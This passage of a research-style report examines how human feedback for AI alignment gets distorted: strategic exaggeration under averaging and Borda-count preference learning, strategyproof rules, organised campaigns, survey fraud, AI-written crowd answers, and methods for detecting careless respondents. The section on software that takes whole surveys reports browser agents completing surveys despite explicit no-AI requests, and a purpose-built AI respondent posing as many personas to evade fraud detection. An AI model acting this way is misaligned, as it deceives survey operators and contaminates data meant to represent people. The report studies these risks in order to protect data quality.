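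The median, or middle rating, stays at 50. The strictest person could move it only by giving a rating below 50, which would lower the result. Someone who wants the result as close as possible to their own view therefore has no reason to exaggerate. Economists call a rule with this property strategyproof. The drawback is that a sincere rating of 100 doesn't move the median either.

If the two strictest people both answer 100, the mean rises to 62. If the two most lenient people respond by answering 0, it falls back to 50, close to the mean of everyone's honest answers. But the ratings are now 0, 0, 50, 100 and 100, so five people with moderate differences appear sharply divided. Exaggeration on both sides may therefore barely change an average while badly distorting a dataset designed to record disagreement, such as PRISM or PluriHarms.

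On a panel of 100, as in PluriHarms, a change from 70 to 100 moves the average by only 0.3 points.

### Preference learning as a Borda count

People may be able to manipulate a ranking built from many choices between two options, even though they cannot exaggerate in any single choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when answers depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a respondent's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the respondent's identity.

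In one hypothetical example, a chatbot advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. A few users need that information badly. Each comparison counts the same however much it matters to the person making it, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning ranks options by their Borda count, a score from an old voting rule. An option's Borda count is the share of respondents who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of every pair and a model that can give each option any score.

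Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the proof. Training the Bradley–Terry model stops when no change to any score would improve the fit. For each option *y*, this happens when

average over *z* of P(*y* beats *z*) = average over *z* of 1 / (1 + e^−(s_y − s_z))

where *z* runs over all the options and a comparison of *y* with itself counts as a tie. The left side comes from the respondents and rises with the Borda count. The right side is the same increasing function of s_y for every option. An option with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

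A Borda count lets people help their favourite by lying about how they rank its rivals. Suppose 100 people compare three responses to a question about drug overdoses. Response A gives full information, B gives a brief warning and a helpline, and C is gibberish. Fifty-five people prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 45 prefer B to A and A to C.

| Answers | Borda count of A | Borda count of B | Borda count of C |
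|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is sincere | 0.775 | 0.725 | 0 |
| 11 supporters of B claim to prefer C to A | 0.720 | 0.725 | 0.055 |
| Everyone ranks their favourite's main rival below C | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.500 |

B's supporters can't help B any further in the direct comparison with A, because they already vote for B. But if 11 of them claim that gibberish is better than A, B comes first. If both camps do this, A wins again and the gibberish finishes second.

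The lie helps B's supporters only if the developer then favours whichever response has the highest score. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, analysed a model that instead reproduces the respondents' vote shares, so that it answers each question as a randomly chosen respondent would. A false vote for C over A would then only make the model choose C more often when those were the options, which B's supporters do not want. Under these conditions, and if people's preferences follow a fixed set of features, nobody gains by lying in a plain vote.

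Exaggeration can still benefit respondents when honest answers vary. Someone who would honestly choose A three times out of four can gain by choosing it every time.

Chatbot training falls between the two cases, because it pushes the model towards high-scoring responses but penalises it for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The incentive to lie therefore exists in principle, but its size in practice is unknown. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first reduce each pair to a majority verdict, which amounts to ranking options by how many others they beat. In the example, A would then win even if all 45 supporters of B lied, because 55 people would still prefer A to C. However, the developer could no longer tell a narrow majority from a unanimous one.

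### Rules that remove the reason to lie

According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule, under which no voter can gain by misreporting, must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) extended this result to human feedback in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They proved that with *k* respondents, any fully strategyproof method may achieve only 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction, or a tenth with ten respondents.

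Ignoring strategic misreporting can also badly distort the result. Kleine Buening and colleagues constructed a case in which one respondent makes the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. This person disagrees strongly with everyone else and gains influence by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about.

Both results describe the worst case. To do better in more favourable conditions, Kleine Buening and colleagues proposed a method based on the median:

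1. Use each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gives to each feature of a response, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature.
3. Choose the behaviour that does best when the errors in those estimates are as unfavourable as possible.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration here, as it did with the harm ratings. Some incentive to lie remains because the weights are only estimates, but the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per person, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. PRISM collected about 46 ratings per person, which is not many for estimating someone's weights on dozens of features.

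Adding people also raises part of the guaranteed limit on the method's shortfall. If the panel doubles, each person must make four times as many comparisons to hold that part steady. The guarantee also assumes that a developer can adjust every feature independently, which is doubtful when, for example, more detail about drug doses means less caution. Kleine Buening and colleagues offer proofs but no experiments.

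Wojtowicz and colleagues examined a simpler strategyproof rule, the random dictatorship, which picks a respondent at random for each question and follows their choice. Respondents cannot gain by lying, because their answers matter only when the rule picks them. The researchers showed that a developer can build a single model that at least closely approximates the rule's average behaviour, without running a lottery.

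This rule gives up some of the benefit people could have had from a compromise. Using data on real choices, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated this loss at 16 per cent for kidney allocation, 26 per cent for chatbot responses, 31 per cent for distributing donated food and 42 per cent for the Moral Machine. These losses are serious but far smaller than the worst case, because people agree about a good deal. The Moral Machine figure may be too high. In a separate test, the same kind of model predicted only 60 per cent of choices it had not seen, so some of the apparent disagreement between visitors is probably noise.

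A strategyproof rule discourages only people who lie to get the result they want, so it gives jokers no reason to stop. Under a random dictatorship, if 1 per cent of respondents are jokers, they decide 1 per cent of the model's answers.

### Paying for honesty without an answer key

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses payments that could encourage honest feedback when nobody can check the answers. These include peer prediction, which pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's, and the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004.

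The crudest version pays respondents when they match another person chosen at random, so anyone who thinks they are in a minority can expect to earn more by lying. Someone who finds an act acceptable but thinks only 40 per cent of others agree would expect to match 40 per cent of the time by telling the truth and 60 per cent by lying.

The Bayesian truth serum also asks people to predict how others will answer, then rewards answers that prove more common than people predicted. The main part of the payoff is

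score = ln(share who gave the answer / average prediction of that share)

where the average is a geometric mean. A second part rewards accurate predictions. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to other people's, so that those who hold a view expect it to be more common than others do.

Suppose people who find an act acceptable expect 40 per cent of respondents to agree with them, while everyone else expects 20 per cent to find it acceptable. A person in the first group therefore expects 40 per cent of respondents to predict 40 per cent and the rest to predict 20 per cent. The geometric mean of those predictions is 26.4 per cent, so this person expects to score ln(0.40/0.264) = 0.42 by telling the truth. The other expected scores are calculated the same way.

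| Respondent's real view | Expected score for "acceptable" | Expected score for "unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0.42 | −0.17 |
| Unacceptable | −0.14 | 0.06 |

Both kinds of respondent earn more by answering honestly. At £1 a point, the first gains about 59p and the second about 20p.

The calculation assumes that people reason this way and expect others to answer honestly. Groups can defeat simple matching payments by agreeing in advance to choose the first option every time. 59p will not deter someone who cares a great deal about what a chatbot tells millions of people. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and visitors to a free website like the Moral Machine are not paid.

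### What is known about real annotators

The evidence that annotators lie to steer a model is almost entirely theoretical. Siththaranjan et al. and Kleine Buening et al. proved that people could gain by misreporting, but did not test whether anyone does. Wojtowicz et al. used real people's choices but treated them as sincere. An and Du's 2026 review of the field, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, still lists robustness to strategic manipulation as an unsolved problem.

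Paid annotators may also be strategic about saving effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models an annotator who decides how often to answer carefully, based on how the company checks and pays for the work, and otherwise flips a coin. The careless answers are therefore random and don't favour one side. Most paid annotators probably have more to gain from saving time than from shifting a model's behaviour. They judge pairs that someone else selected, may not know how the developer will combine the answers, and are often one of hundreds. Someone with strong political views could still mark down every response that favours the other side, even without knowing what a Borda count is.

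### Organised campaigns

People have more reason to steer a result when they act together and know what their answers will affect. In a clear example from outside AI, the US Federal Communications Commission invited public comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules and received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million of them in support of the repeal, and one college student who opposed it had submitted more than 7 million.

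A campaign can also distort a result without any false answers. If an advocacy group asks its members to vote in an open consultation on a chatbot's rules, the result will misrepresent the public even if they all vote as they really think. Attention checks and strategyproof rules cannot correct this, because the problem is who took part.

Campaigners who can write the options can also influence a ranking by adding near-copies of an existing response, which Halpern and colleagues point out can change the order of the others. Suppose 55 per cent of people prefer response A to B, 70 per cent prefer A to D, and 78 per cent prefer B to D. A's Borda count is 0.625 and B's is 0.615. If someone adds a reworded copy of D, the counts become 0.65 and 0.67, and B overtakes A although nobody has changed their mind. An open project like OpenAssistant, where volunteers wrote responses as well as rating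 them, would be vulnerable to this.

Organisers can limit campaigns by inviting a sample of people instead of opening the vote to everyone, though each campaigner who gets into a small sample has more influence. Requiring broad support protects better against campaigns to pass a principle than against campaigns to block one. Suppose 1,000 sincere people vote and a principle needs 80 per cent support to enter a chatbot's constitution. A campaign would need 2,000 extra votes to pass a principle that 40 per cent of the sincere voters support, but only 63 to block one that 85 per cent support.

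## Paid fraud and answers written by AI

Unlike campaigners, most paid respondents have little reason to care about the result of a vote, and someone who only wants the fee can earn it with any answer that the researchers accept.

### What payment per task rewards

Crowdwork platforms and survey panels usually pay a fixed sum for each completed task. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) paid $2.40 for a survey on content moderation that took a median of 13 minutes, which is about $11 an hour. Someone who clicks through the same survey in three minutes earns $48 an hour if the researchers accept the work. A second account lets that person collect the fee twice, and a program that fills in the answers lets one person run many accounts at once.

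Payment also gives people a reason to lie about who they are, since many surveys admit only residents of one country or members of one group. Surveys that choose addresses at random and send invitations by post largely avoid this. Courtney Kennedy of Pew Research Center points out in *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026) that people who can take part only by invitation can't open several accounts or take survey after survey for the money. People sign themselves up for opt-in panels, often after seeing an online advertisement. Mechanical Turk and Prolific, which supplied most of the paid moral judgments described so far, are also opt-in.

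### Six samples and 375,834 written answers

In March and April 2019, Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to people from six online sources, one of which was the crowdsourced poll discussed earlier. Pew used the same four criteria, such as approving of everything, to identify bogus respondents in all six.

| Source | Interviews | Bogus |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourcing platform | 10,879 | 7% |
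| Opt-in panel 1 | 10,002 | 6% |
| Opt-in panel 2 | 10,000 | 4% |
| Opt-in panel 3 | 11,054 | 6% |
| Random-address panel 1 | 10,178 | 1% |
| Random-address panel 2 | 10,526 | 1% |

Much of the evidence came from six open-ended questions, such as how people were feeling that day and what they wanted leaders in Washington to get done. Researchers read all 375,834 answers and found 6,670 that did not match the question. About a thousand of these sounded like product reviews. More than 150 people replied "excellent", "great", "good" or something similar when asked which big city was nearest to where they grew up.

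Another 444 answers came from other websites, and nearly all the people who copied them were on the crowdsourcing platform. When asked about leaders in Washington, 117 people pasted text from online biographies of George Washington. They had apparently typed the question into a search engine and copied the top results. A language model would answer about the city rather than the president, so this kind of copying would now be much harder to spot.

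Most of this looks like the work of people rather than programs. Of the 201 respondents who copied anything, only seven did so for all six questions. Gibberish answers contained many Fs, Gs, Hs and Js, which are easy for a person to reach in the middle of a keyboard but no easier than other letters for a program to produce. Pew Research Center nevertheless avoided labelling individual respondents as human or automated.

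Seven questions asked respondents whether they had a favourable or unfavourable view of Vladimir Putin, Theresa May, Emmanuel Macron, Angela Merkel, the 2010 health care law and, in two questions, Donald Trump. Few people sincerely like all of these, but 4 per cent of the crowdsourced respondents gave a favourable answer every time. So did 1 to 3 per cent of people in the opt-in panels and less than 0.5 per cent in the random-address panels.

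Respondents who approved of everything were classed as bogus, which by itself made the bogus group look more approving. Pew Research Center (2020) therefore excluded people who always approved and looked at the rest. Among those who had taken the survey more than once, 42 per cent still had a favourable view of Putin, compared with about 9 per cent of Americans in high-quality polls. The report also found that among people who repeatedly gave answers that did not match the question, 86 per cent of those who approved of Trump also approved of the health care law, compared with 12 per cent of Trump's supporters in the random-address panels. In a follow-up experiment that shuffled the order of the options, people still picked the positive ones, so they were not just clicking on whatever came first.

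Many panel surveys test products, and people who take a lot of them may have learned that praise is a safe answer. The same habit would make more acts seem acceptable in a moral survey and raise the ratings of all responses in a chatbot evaluation.

Ordinary quality checks missed most of these people. 84 per cent of them passed an attention check, and 87 per cent passed a check for answering too fast. The rates of 4 to 7 per cent are probably low estimates for opt-in sources in 2019, because none of the four criteria would have caught someone who gave false but plausible answers once, from inside the United States. But the researchers deliberately did little cleaning of their own, and a careful pollster might have removed some of the bogus respondents.

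### Young adults who may not be young

A December 2023 poll by *The Economist* and YouGov, a British polling company with a large opt-in panel, suggested that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) reports that the result made international news. Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud* reports that only 3 per cent of young adults agreed with the statement when Pew asked a random sample.

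If 3 per cent is the true figure, the mixture formula implies that at least 17.5 per cent of the young respondents' answers in the opt-in poll were false. That minimum assumes every false answer agreed with the statement. If only half did, 36 per cent of the answers would have to be false. Some people may hide an ugly view from one pollster and admit it to another, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 17 points.

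Pew found the same weakness in other questions. Young opt-in respondents were much more likely than older ones to answer "yes" whatever the truth. Twelve per cent of under-30s claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, compared with 1 per cent of people aged 65 and over. Mercer suggested that many of these respondents only claim to be young, which fits the way panels work, as a British case later showed.

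### The withdrawn survey of British churchgoing

In April 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, based on opt-in surveys by YouGov. According to the surveys, 12 per cent of adults in England and Wales attended church at least once a month in 2024, up from 8 per cent in 2018. The share of churchgoing Christians among people aged 18 to 34 had apparently more than tripled.

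Surveys of random samples did not show a revival in churchgoing. In the British Social Attitudes survey, the share of adults who were Christian and went to church at least monthly fell from 12 to 9 per cent between 2018 and 2024, and from 8 to 6 per cent among those under 35, according to Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?*. The sociologist David Voas noted that large denominations' own attendance figures were also still below pre-pandemic levels.

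The Bible Society withdrew its "Quiet Revival" report in March 2026. In *Bible Society withdraws its "Quiet Revival" report*, its chief executive, Williams (2026), said that the charity had sought and received assurances about the data for 15 months before YouGov confirmed that it had failed to activate key quality controls. An earlier review by the YouGov team had found no problem. The society told The Tablet, in *Bible Society pulls flawed 'Quiet Revival' report*, that as a client it could not inspect the fraud-detection systems. An AI developer who buys judgments from a survey company would be in much the same position.

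YouGov's *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* reported that the groups the survey emphasised had contained an unusual number of fraudulent respondents, enough to change the main result by a few percentage points. The survey had set quotas for young people of different ethnicities so that these small groups would be properly represented, but this made it more vulnerable to fraud. Panels have few genuine members in such groups, and fraudsters target them because they expect more invitations and therefore more rewards.

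A small share of fraudulent answers could have produced the rise. If the true figure was 9 per cent and every false answer claimed monthly attendance, false answers could have raised the reported figure to 12 per cent by making up 3.3 per cent of the total. If only half of them claimed it, they would have had to make up 7.3 per cent. YouGov does not know the full effect, because it cannot apply all of its newer checks to old data. The unusual sample design may also have played a part.

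The society still maintained that its general thesis was right, according to Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026). The next British Social Attitudes survey gave that thesis little support. *No revival in sight* (2026), by NatCen, which runs the survey, reports that 4 per cent of under-35s attended a Christian service weekly in 2025, compared with 5 per cent in 2018.

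Critics could challenge the church figures using random samples and attendance records. A false estimate of how many young people find a chatbot's response harmful could go unchallenged for much longer, because nobody keeps records of moral opinions.

### 140 usable submissions from 500

Lerner and colleagues encountered the problem while collecting judgments meant for training AI. They showed people pairs of online comments that differed mainly in the group mentioned, such as Muslims in one and Lutherans in the other, and asked whether it would be unfair to delete one comment but not the other. On Mechanical Turk, they admitted only US workers with at least 5,000 completed tasks and a 95 per cent acceptance rate or higher.

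The first 500 submissions arrived within four hours, and only 140 were usable. The team judged them partly by asking workers to explain one of their choices in writing. A 12-minute time limit may have rushed some honest workers, since the median time on Prolific was 13 minutes. But a later batch without the limit was about as poor, so the limit probably explains little of the poor quality.

When Lerner and colleagues added a test of two multiple-choice questions that workers had to answer correctly before starting, the acceptance rate rose from 28 to 65 per cent. But collecting 203 more submissions took about three weeks. If 65 per cent of those were usable, the team gained about 130 usable submissions in that time, compared with 140 in the first four hours. They dropped the test to save time.

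Fraud persists because it pays even when researchers reject most of it. At an acceptance rate of 28 per cent, a worker who spends three minutes on each $2.40 survey earns about $13 an hour, more than the $11 an honest worker earns. Repeated rejections should eventually shut such a worker out, but only if researchers notice the bad work and report it. Each submission also contained judgments on 20 pairs of comments, so the 360 rejected submissions contained 7,200 judgments. Without the written explanations, many of those could have entered the data as opinions about fairness.

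### How many crowd workers use AI

Early studies measured the use of AI in writing tasks. In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the Mechanical Turk workers in their study used a language model to summarise text. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, point out that summarising is unlike most survey work. They also report that 34 per cent of participants in a study by Zhang and colleagues said they had used a language model in an online survey, and that up to 45 per cent of those in a study by Rilla and colleagues copied or pasted text.

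The 45 per cent is an upper limit, because people also copy and paste for reasons other than using a language model. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) cite it in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* as the share of submissions that came through a language model, which makes the problem look better measured than it is.

Xu and Malkin ran a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They suspected people of using AI if they copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted at least once for each open question, or admitted using AI. They suspected 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8 per cent) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84 per cent). The samples were small, so the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at about 3 to 19 per cent and 71 to 91 per cent, but the gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance. About two fifths of the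 Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some of them were working together or were the same person.

An answer suspected of involving AI is not necessarily contaminated. A respondent may use a chatbot only to correct the grammar of a sincere opinion, or may paste in the question and submit the chatbot's reply. Xu and Malkin could not tell these two uses apart. When they blocked copying and pasting for another 51 people on Mechanical Turk, about 29 per cent gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed an explanation. Evidently, many of these workers gave careless answers when they could not paste in ones written by AI.

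Researchers' experience is consistent with widespread use of AI to write answers, but cannot show how common it is. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowds. Forty-four of the 100 had seen answers that they believed AI had written. The figure was 60 per cent among those with more than five years' experience, who had run studies for longer and may also be better at noticing AI's use. Six of the 44 had kept such answers and treated them like any others. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

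### Software that takes the whole survey

Copying a question into a chatbot still takes a person's time, and it mainly helps with written answers. The AI respondent that Westwood built in 2025 completed entire surveys, including the multiple-choice questions. It passed attention checks and other standard quality checks. According to Pew Research Center, it could also adopt many personas while evading the fraud detection that survey companies use. This shows that automated fraud of this kind is possible, but not that it is common.

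Xu and Malkin saw no sign of AI agents among their 250 participants in mid-2025. In February 2026 they tested three commercial agents that can operate a web browser. The agents completed the drone survey in 63 of 270 attempts. Gemini refused every time because the consent form called for human answers. Claude completed the basic version about half the time when simply told to fill it in, but never when the survey explicitly asked people not to use AI. Perplexity sometimes went ahead despite that request. In almost every completed survey, the agent disclosed that an AI had filled it in.

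Relying on that honesty is risky. Westwood's respondent shows what someone can build on purpose, and someone who wants money from hundreds of surveys can choose the software that refuses least. Agents also change so fast that tests from early 2026 are a poor guide to what they do now.

### Why AI-written answers do not behave like random ones

Workers who click at random give scattered answers, whereas a language model tends to give the same or similar answers each time. Two workers who have never met can therefore submit nearly the same opinion if both use one.

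Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer response A to response B, and 30 per cent of all answers are contaminated. The table compares random clicks with answers from a model that always chooses the same response.

| Contaminated answers | Observed share for A | Chance that two respondents agree | Chance that at least four of five choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 58% | 53% |
| Random clicks | 64% | 54% | 41% |
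| A model that always chooses A | 79% | 67% | 72% |
| A model that always chooses B | 49% | 50% | 18% |

Random clicks lower the agreement between respondents, so a careful researcher may suspect a problem. AI-written answers that match the majority view raise agreement and make the data look better than sincere answers would. A rule like the one in ETHICS, which required four out of five workers to agree, would then keep more of the contested questions it was meant to remove. If the AI-written answers match the minority view instead, they reverse the verdict.

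The spread of ratings on a scale narrows in the same way. Suppose sincere ratings of a request's harm average 50 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 25. If three in ten answers are random slider positions, the standard deviation rises to about 26. If those answers instead come from a model that always gives 60, the standard deviation falls to about 21, and people appear to agree more than they do.

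The calculations exaggerate the effect because they assume a perfectly consistent model. Workers use different chatbots, which can give different answers. In Xu and Malkin's informal trials, a question about an ideal dinner guest often produced Leonardo da Vinci from ChatGPT, Ada Lovelace from Gemini and Elon Musk from Grok. Workers may also tell a chatbot which side to take.

The drone survey gives some direct evidence that AI use narrows the range of answers. Asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users chose a scientist, including six who named Alan Turing. Of the other 153 people, only one chose a scientist, and many named a relative or a friend. On a question about how drone operators should handle personal data, the suspected AI answers covered a median of four themes each, compared with one for the rest. They still resembled one another more closely,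 with an average similarity score of 0.54 compared with 0.35. Part of that gap may come from length, since long answers to the same question have more room to overlap.

A more serious difficulty is that 41 of the 46 suspected AI users came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the other 153 people came from Prolific, so comparing the two groups also compares the platforms. This matters less for the dinner guests, whose names are recognisably a chatbot's choices, than for the multiple-choice questions. Suspected AI users were more comfortable with drones filming them in private places such as bedrooms and more likely to say they had flown a drone. These could be a model's answers, but they also look a lot like the indiscriminate yes-saying that Pew found in 2019.

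The second explanation has some support. Only 67 per cent of suspected AI users correctly answered a multiple-choice question about what they had just been shown, compared with 91 per cent of the others. Three leading models all answered it correctly, so many of these people probably used AI for the writing and then clicked through the rest themselves without reading. If raters of chatbot responses do the same, their written comments will look AI-generated while their ratings are close to random, and someone who checks only the comments may misjudge what is wrong with the ratings.

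### A model's values returned as human opinion

A worker who has an AI model answer a moral comparison submits the model's preference as their own. Kilov and colleagues note that a model judging other models' responses can favour whichever response comes first, longer responses and its own writing. A developer who trains a new chatbot on such answers would reward it for matching an older one's preferences, while believing that those preferences came from people.

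Each step is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Xu and Malkin measured AI use in a survey about privacy, and Velutharambath and colleagues asked about written answers, so neither study shows how often paid raters let a model choose between two chatbot responses. Raters also save less work by having a model make that choice than by having it write a paragraph. They are probably most tempted to use one when they must read long responses or justify their choices. Of the 127 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues what effects AI-written answers were likely to have, 24 mentioned answers becoming more alike and 12 mentioned the danger of training future systems on them, but these were opinions rather than measurements.

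AI-written answers can also distort tests that compare AI with people. Kilov and colleagues regard contaminated crowd data as a threat to the human baselines used in moral evaluations, and designed a test of moral sensitivity that needs no new human answers. Suppose a model gives the same verdict as a sincere respondent 70 per cent of the time and repeats its own verdicts 95 per cent of the time. If workers used that model to write 30 per cent of the supposedly human answers, its measured agreement with people would be 77.5 per cent, and the extra 7.5 points would come from comparing the model with its own answers.

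## Detecting contaminated answers

Researchers can correct for jokes, careless clicks, deliberate exaggeration and supposedly human answers written by a language model only if they know which answers are affected. Survey researchers have many ways to look for false answers, but they developed most of them for questions about facts, habits or personality. Some work equally well on moral questions, but others make it easy to mistake an unusual opinion for a careless answer.

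### Attention checks

An attention check has a right answer that does not depend on anyone's opinions. In the simplest kind, called an instructed response, one line in a grid of questions is an instruction to tick "oppose". A harder kind hides the instruction in the wording of a question about something else. For example, a question about which news websites people use may include an instruction to ignore the question and tick two particular sites.

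Researchers can rarely find out whether people who fail such checks also give false answers elsewhere. *Three Essays on Survey Methods and Their Applications to Measuring Political Behavior* (Li, 2022) describes an exception. After the November 2018 election, Li and R. Michael Alvarez surveyed 6,952 registered voters in Orange County, California, and compared their answers with official voting records. Fifteen per cent failed the instructed-response check and 45 per cent failed the harder one.

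People who failed the attention checks were less accurate, though most still answered accurately. Of those who failed the instructed-response check, 18.4 per cent misreported whether they had voted in the 2018 primary, compared with 12.9 per cent of those who passed. For the harder check, the figures were 17.4 and 10.6 per cent. Removing everyone who failed either check would therefore have discarded more than four accurate answers for every false one. Many of the errors among people who passed were probably lapses of memory or attempts to look like a good citizen, which attention checks don't detect.

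People who failed attention checks were up to 8 percentage points less likely to have voted, so leaving them out did not improve the estimate of turnout. It did improve the estimate of how many people voted by mail, because attentive and inattentive voters were equally likely to vote by mail.

The design of a check also affects who fails it. In a 2014 survey of Californians that Li also discusses, one check told people to type "government" in a box below a long list of options. Most of those who failed had left the box empty, and they differed little from those who passed. They may have overlooked the box or seen no point in the request. Unlike the survey's other two checks, it did not mention quality control.

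*Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* (Kane, Velez and Barabas, 2023) proposes a check that more closely resembles the real task. Before the main experiment, all participants read the same neutral passage of about 140 words, for example on scientific publishing, and answer factual questions about it. Those who answered correctly reacted more strongly to the later experiments, as one would expect if they had read the material. Participants' party, ideology and interest in politics did not consistently predict whether they passed, though age and race modestly did.

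A passage like this would suit people who are about to compare long chatbot responses. It also avoids a problem with the check in Westwood and colleagues' research on political violence. That check asked about a detail of the same violent story that people then had to judge.

Attention checks don't catch people who read carefully but answer as a joke or exaggerate on purpose. The bogus respondents Pew identified mostly passed their attention checks, and so did Westwood's AI respondent.

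### Impossible claims and the people who said they drank bleach

Researchers can catch some insincere and careless respondents by asking about things that cannot be true. The best-known demonstration began with a May 2020 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in which 4 per cent of respondents said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to prevent COVID-19. The figures for soapy water and household cleaner were also 4 per cent. Each figure would amount to about ten million American adults. Yet poison centres received only about 3,000 more calls about disinfectants in the first three months of 2020 than in the same months of 2019.

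In *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023) repeated the survey with 600 people in June 2020 and 688 in July, using the same questions and the same company to find respondents. They got 4 per cent for all three practices both times, but they had also added checks. One asked which of four words was most closely related to a common word. In June, they also asked three questions whose only plausible answer was "no". About 12 per cent said they knew the meaning of "wuttlet", an invented word, 12 per cent said they could name every senator in American history from memory, and 6 per cent said they had suffered a fatal heart attack.

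In July, 55 people said they had swallowed or gargled at least one of the cleaning products, and 43 of them had failed a check. The other 12 were asked whether they had really done it or had ticked the wrong answer by mistake. Only three stood by their answer, and two of them said they had done so unintentionally. The third claimed to be 20 years old, have four children and weigh 1,900 pounds, and described the cleaning method as "YXgyvuguhih".

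Litman and colleagues conclude that all the reports came from problematic respondents. For July, this is partly true by definition, because they counted anyone who withdrew the claim as problematic. In June, when there were no follow-up questions, 1.3 per cent of the people who passed every check still said they had drunk or gargled a cleaning product, so the checks alone were not enough. The conclusion is still convincing, because most of the July respondents who passed the checks and made the claim later withdrew it, and nobody gave a believable account of drinking or gargling a product.

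Impossible claims are most useful for catching people who say "yes" to everything and jokers who enjoy absurd answers. Someone who answers by coin flip will reject one such claim half the time and three an eighth of the time, and someone who always says "no" will reject them all. The claims should be impossible rather than rare, because people with unusual lives can sincerely report rare things, as critics of Robinson-Cimpian's screen for joking teenagers pointed out.

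### Speed, repetition and unusual patterns

Other methods need no extra questions. Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024), in *Careless responding detection revisited*, tested 14 of them in an experiment that assigned some people to answer carelessly, so they knew who was careless. They showed 357 Swiss conscripts a five-minute video of an actor playing an officer candidate, then asked them to rate the candidate's personality on 60 questions. They told a third of the conscripts to answer carefully throughout, another third to answer the last 20 questions as if they wanted to finish quickly without getting caught, and the rest to answer all 60 that way.

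The table gives the chance that each measure ranks a randomly chosen careless person as more suspicious than a randomly chosen careful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure | Careless for the last third | Careless throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Longest run of identical answers | No better than chance | 0.64 |
| Distance from typical answers | 0.84 | 0.79 |
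| Consistency between related questions | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Three impossible claims, such as never having brushed one's teeth | 0.66 | 0.76 |

Response time works well for detecting people who rush through the whole survey, but an average misses those who rush only near the end. Checking for long runs of the same answer catches people who click down one column, but not those who vary their clicks. On moral questions, a long run may also be sincere, since someone who reads about ten acts of cruelty can honestly call all ten unacceptable. If the software shuffles the sides on which options appear, it is safer to look for runs of the same position, such as always choosing the left-hand picture.

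The usual measure of distance from typical answers is the Mahalanobis distance,

D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

where x is the list of one person's answers, m is the list of average answers, and S records how answers to different questions vary together. The distance is large for someone who gives rare answers, and also for someone who combines common answers in a rare way. If most people who condemn eating meat also condemn wearing fur, a person who condemns one and approves of the other will have a larger distance than someone who condemns both.

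To measure consistency, the analyst splits the questions about each trait into two halves, scores each half, and correlates a person's two sets of scores. A careful person who rates the officer as sociable on one half should also do so on the other.

Combining all the effective measures worked best. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of careful people, the combination caught 69 per cent of those who were careless for the last third of the questionnaire and 73 per cent of those careless throughout. The impossible claims alone caught 35 and 47 per cent of these groups. The combination's rates may be too optimistic, because Goldammer and colleagues seem to have fitted it to the same people they tested it on.

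*Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting* (Schroeders, Schmidt and Gnambs, 2021) reports much less success. The researchers also told some people to answer carelessly, but in a personality questionnaire. The Mahalanobis distance caught only 18 per cent of the careless group and wrongly flagged 13 per cent of the rest. A machine-learning model that used answers and response times caught 60 per cent but wrongly flagged 29 per cent.

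The same methods had done far better on simulated data. The Mahalanobis distance had caught every simulated respondent who answered at random, but only 18 per cent of those who favoured the midpoint and 3 per cent of those who repeated a pattern such as 1-2-3-4-5. Real careless answers evidently do not look much like random ones. Some people in the experiment may also have ignored their instructions, which would make any method look worse.

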